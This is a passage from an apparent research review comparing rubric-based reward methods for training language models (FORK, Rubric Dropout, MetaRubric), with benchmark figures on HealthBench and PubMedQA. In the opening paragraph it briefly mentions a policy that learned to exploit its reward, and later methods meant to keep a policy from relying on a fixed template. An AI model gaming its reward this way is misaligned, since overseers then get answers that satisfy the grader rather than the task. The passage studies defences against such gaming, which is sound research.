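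Ryu and colleagues also tried two versions of FORK in which a model wrote criteria for precision. In one, the model wrote them before training, after comparing the untrained model with a policy that had already learned to exploit the ordinary reward. In the other, it rewrote them at every training step. The version with fixed criteria won 20.7% of comparisons, and the version with changing criteria won 14.3%. With different instructions for the judge, these figures rose to 88.6% and 65.2%. Such a large shift makes the absolute numbers hard to trust, but the fixed criteria did better both times. Basing criteria on how a policy goes wrong may matter more than updating them constantly, and RRD could include answers from such a policy among its sampled responses.

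*Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes the reward without writing new criteria. At each training step, it randomly leaves out part of the rubric and scores every answer to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the policy can't rely on a fixed template.

*MetaRubric* mostly clarifies existing criteria. It keeps the rubric fixed for a stage of training, then gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites vague criteria, so that "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision must keep the original requirement and bring the judge's verdicts on separate answers closer to those of a stronger panel. On HealthBench, the method revised 45.2% of 10,448 criteria and lengthened the average description from 40.8 to 46.3 words.

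It also changes how the judge gives credit. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts, so an answer that lacks the required content gets no credit for that criterion, even if the judge thinks the answer meets it.

The researchers report gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points over GRPO with a fixed rubric on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical abstracts. Most of that gain also appeared when they used Dr.GRPO, the training algorithm in RRD, without MetaRubric:

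| Policy | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

On HealthBench-Hard, Dr.GRPO scored slightly higher than MetaRubric for Qwen3-4B (13.28 versus 13.02). Each result comes from one run, so there is only weak evidence that revising the rubric works better than using a good algorithm with a fixed rubric.

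The runs that used MetaRubric's final rubric from the start are more relevant to RRD. They scored lower than ordinary GRPO with the initial, less refined rubric: 9.04 versus 10.56 on HealthBench-Hard, and 21.78 versus 23.18 on a benchmark of dental X-rays.
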